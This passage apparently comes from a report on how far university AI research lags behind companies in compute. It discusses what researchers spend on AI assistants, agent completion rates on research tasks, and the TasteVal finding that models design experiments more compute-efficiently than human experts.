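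Moonshot and Amazon trained these models with resources that almost no university has, so neither measure shows how far behind universities are. Academics gain from the short lag mainly by using recent models that fit on their machines, and companies could stop releasing such models.

### AI systems as a research resource

Better methods appear to matter more than larger budgets at the leading companies too. In his December 2026 article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms, so people with good ideas and few chips may still be at a disadvantage.

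Companies now also use compute for research by running AI models as assistants. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, one researcher would use $250,000 of AI in about 104 days, which is the price Khandelwal and colleagues give for a machine with eight H100s. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, so universities, which have to pay for access, would find this level of use harder to match.

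The assistants are far from fully replacing researchers. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Even so, a university group that can't afford the assistants may fall behind in labour as well as hardware.

AI assistance could also help groups with few GPUs if it reduces the number of experiments they need. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

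For a group with four GPUs, a 2.3-fold saving would be like having about nine. The saving applies only to the compute for experiments, so the group would still have to pay for the model that designs them. Eight problems are too few to show how well the result would hold in other research.

A university can rent Opus 5.5 to plan its experiments better, but a company can use the same model to plan experiments that run on thousands of GPUs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can also use their newest models in their own research before anyone else can rent them.
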